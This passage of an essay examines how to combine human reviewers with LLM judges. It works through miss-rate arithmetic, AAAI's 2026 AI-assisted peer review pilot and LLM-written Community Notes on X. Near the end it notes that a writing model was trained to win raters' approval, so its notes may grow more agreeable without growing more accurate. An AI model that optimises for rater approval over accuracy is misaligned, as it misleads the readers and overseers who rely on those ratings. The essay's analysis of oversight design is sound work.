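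The cost of showing the judge's verdict first is easy to add to the example. Suppose people read everything, but on a share *a* of the texts they simply follow the verdict on the screen. The miss rate of the parallel arrangement is then

- *m*₁ × (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*₂)

If people follow the judge half the time, they do the same amount of reading but let through 6 bad texts instead of 2. If they always follow it, they let through 10, and the 10,000 readings the organisation paid for have no effect.

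When people only confirm flags, by contrast, following the judge at *a* = 0.5 lets fewer bad texts through (19 instead of 28), but people reject 260 good texts instead of 25. Hiding the verdict therefore matters most for texts the judge has accepted.

The person should decide first, and the comparison should come afterwards:

1. The person reads the text without seeing the judge's verdict, score or reasons, and records a verdict with a reason.
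2. The software compares the two verdicts.
3. If they differ over a definite fault, someone checks whether the fault is there. If they differ over a matter of judgement, further people give an opinion without knowing who took which side.
4. The organisation keeps the person's first verdict on record, even if the person later changes it. Without the first verdicts, nobody can measure how often the person and the judge make the same mistakes.

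The two verdicts differ on about 970 of 10,000 texts. If the checks on those texts are accurate, 2 bad texts are accepted, and the only good texts rejected are the 25 that both verdicts rejected. If a single objection were enough to reject a text, 965 good texts would be rejected.

An organisation that can't have people read every text can still hide the judge's verdicts from the people who review. It can shuffle the 585 flagged texts with a few hundred that the judge accepted, and give people the whole pile without saying which are which. The flagged texts keep faults from becoming too rare in the pile, and the accepted ones serve as the audit. When a person passes a flagged text, someone looks at the judge's reason for flagging it before releasing the text.

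Deciding first doesn't help people who know too little about the subject. Before they saw GPT-4's answer, Recchia's participants on average assigned the right answer a probability only slightly above 50%, so their first verdicts carried almost no information. An extended version of the paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. The combination tended to do better than either people or AI alone when people were better at the task, and worse than AI alone when the AI was better. When the LLM judge is clearly more accurate than the person, a disagreement should therefore trigger a check, and the person's verdict shouldn't automatically overrule the judge's.

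In such cases, it may help to show people arguments for each side. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who chatted freely with a model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The extended version reports that these arguments improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong.

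*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* objects instead that grading long answers unaided is slow and tedious, and that people's standards shift as they go. The essay proposes that experts list the information a good answer must contain and leave an LLM to look for it. This uses the experts' time well but, like other checklists of required content, does little to catch wrong statements.

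### Conference papers with an extra AI review

AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence, had an AI model and people review papers in parallel for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review and at least two human ones. An OpenAI model produced the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. They did not reduce the number of human reviews, and the conference still needed more than 28,000 committee members.

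The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and people made every decision, as AAAI had promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). Under AAAI's instructions, reviewers had already written their own reviews when they could first see the AI review, which was once the paper had been rejected or its authors were due to respond. But the senior members who recommended which papers should advance to the second round could see it immediately, so it may have anchored their recommendations.

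The conference surveyed authors and committee members. Of those who answered about an AI review, 53.9% found it useful and 20.2% didn't. Among committee members:

- 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught;
- 46.6% agreed that it raised concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty finding;
- 13.8% said that it changed their evaluation of the paper.

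The first two answers support pairing a person with a model, since each seems to catch things the other misses. The third suggests that the extra review seldom changed a verdict, although even a few changes could be worth a dollar per paper. The survey measured the opinions of people who chose to answer, so it can't show whether the conference accepted better papers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted fault. It caught 63.9% of the faults, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It did best on correctness errors (76.4%) and worst on faults in how a paper presented its significance (44.8%). One LLM planted the faults and another decided whether each review had found them. No human reviewers took the same test, so the figures don't show how many faults one person and one model would catch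 together.

Some researchers now argue for dropping the human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, the comparison covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review, written by Claude Opus, every time. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

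This is good evidence that editors would now rather receive an AI review than a human one. It doesn't show whether AI reviews lead to better decisions, which researchers could test by planting faults in papers or checking which papers were later corrected. King and Worthington suggest that some journals could let an editor decide from the paper, an AI review and the author's response to it. The editor would then see the AI review before forming an opinion, and authors could revise until the AI produced no more criticisms. King and Worthington also suggest a second AI review with a private prompt, which would make it harder for authors to do this.

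### AI writers and human raters on Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note widely only if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting LLMs write notes too, while leaving all the rating to people. X adopted this approach in September 2025.

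*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on Community Notes, describes how the system ran in June 2026. A note generally needs at least 10 ratings before X shows it and at least 5 before X marks it as unhelpful. These minimums are the same for human and AI notes, so the LLMs don't reduce the number of people needed to approve a note. The LLMs save ratings by screening out weak notes before people rate them.

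The largest AI writer does this in several steps. For the broadest of its four main streams of posts, the numbers over four weeks were:

| Step | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that users had questioned in some way | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could succeed | 116,649 |
| An LLM drafts a note | 76,787 |
| LLM judges let the note through to human raters | 8,981 |
| Raters find the note helpful | 946 |

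This is close to a serial arrangement, in which the LLM judges and then the raters have to accept the text. The LLM judges discard 88% of the drafts, and the raters approve only about one in ten of the rest. The raters didn't necessarily dislike the others, since 54% of undecided notes across the site had fewer than 10 ratings, often because few people saw the post. Another model checks the ratings as they arrive and withdraws a note that looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

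As a result, this writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed while using 22% of the ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as everyone else did. The daily number of helpful notes also rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. People still contribute notes that the AI writers don't, since 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) evaluated a different AI writer and found that its notes reached "helpful" status less often than human notes did. The AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's chances. Even so, 13% of the AI writer's notes succeeded, a higher rate than 85% of individual human writers achieved.

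In a newer variant, people help revise the notes as well as rate them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how an experienced volunteer flags a post, an LLM drafts a note, and automatic checks reject drafts that look like spam or seem inaccurate. If a draft fails, the system tries up to ten more times, and each retry gives a bad draft another chance to pass. This makes the checks weaker than they look, so it is more important that people then rate the note and suggest changes.

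Miller and colleagues also trained one of their writing models to win raters' approval, using what people had found helpful before, and customised one of the judges to predict what people would find helpful. The share of notes that raters approve therefore can't show whether the notes are becoming more accurate or only more agreeable. Professional fact-checkers could test this by researching a random sample of the notes that X has shown, without seeing their ratings.
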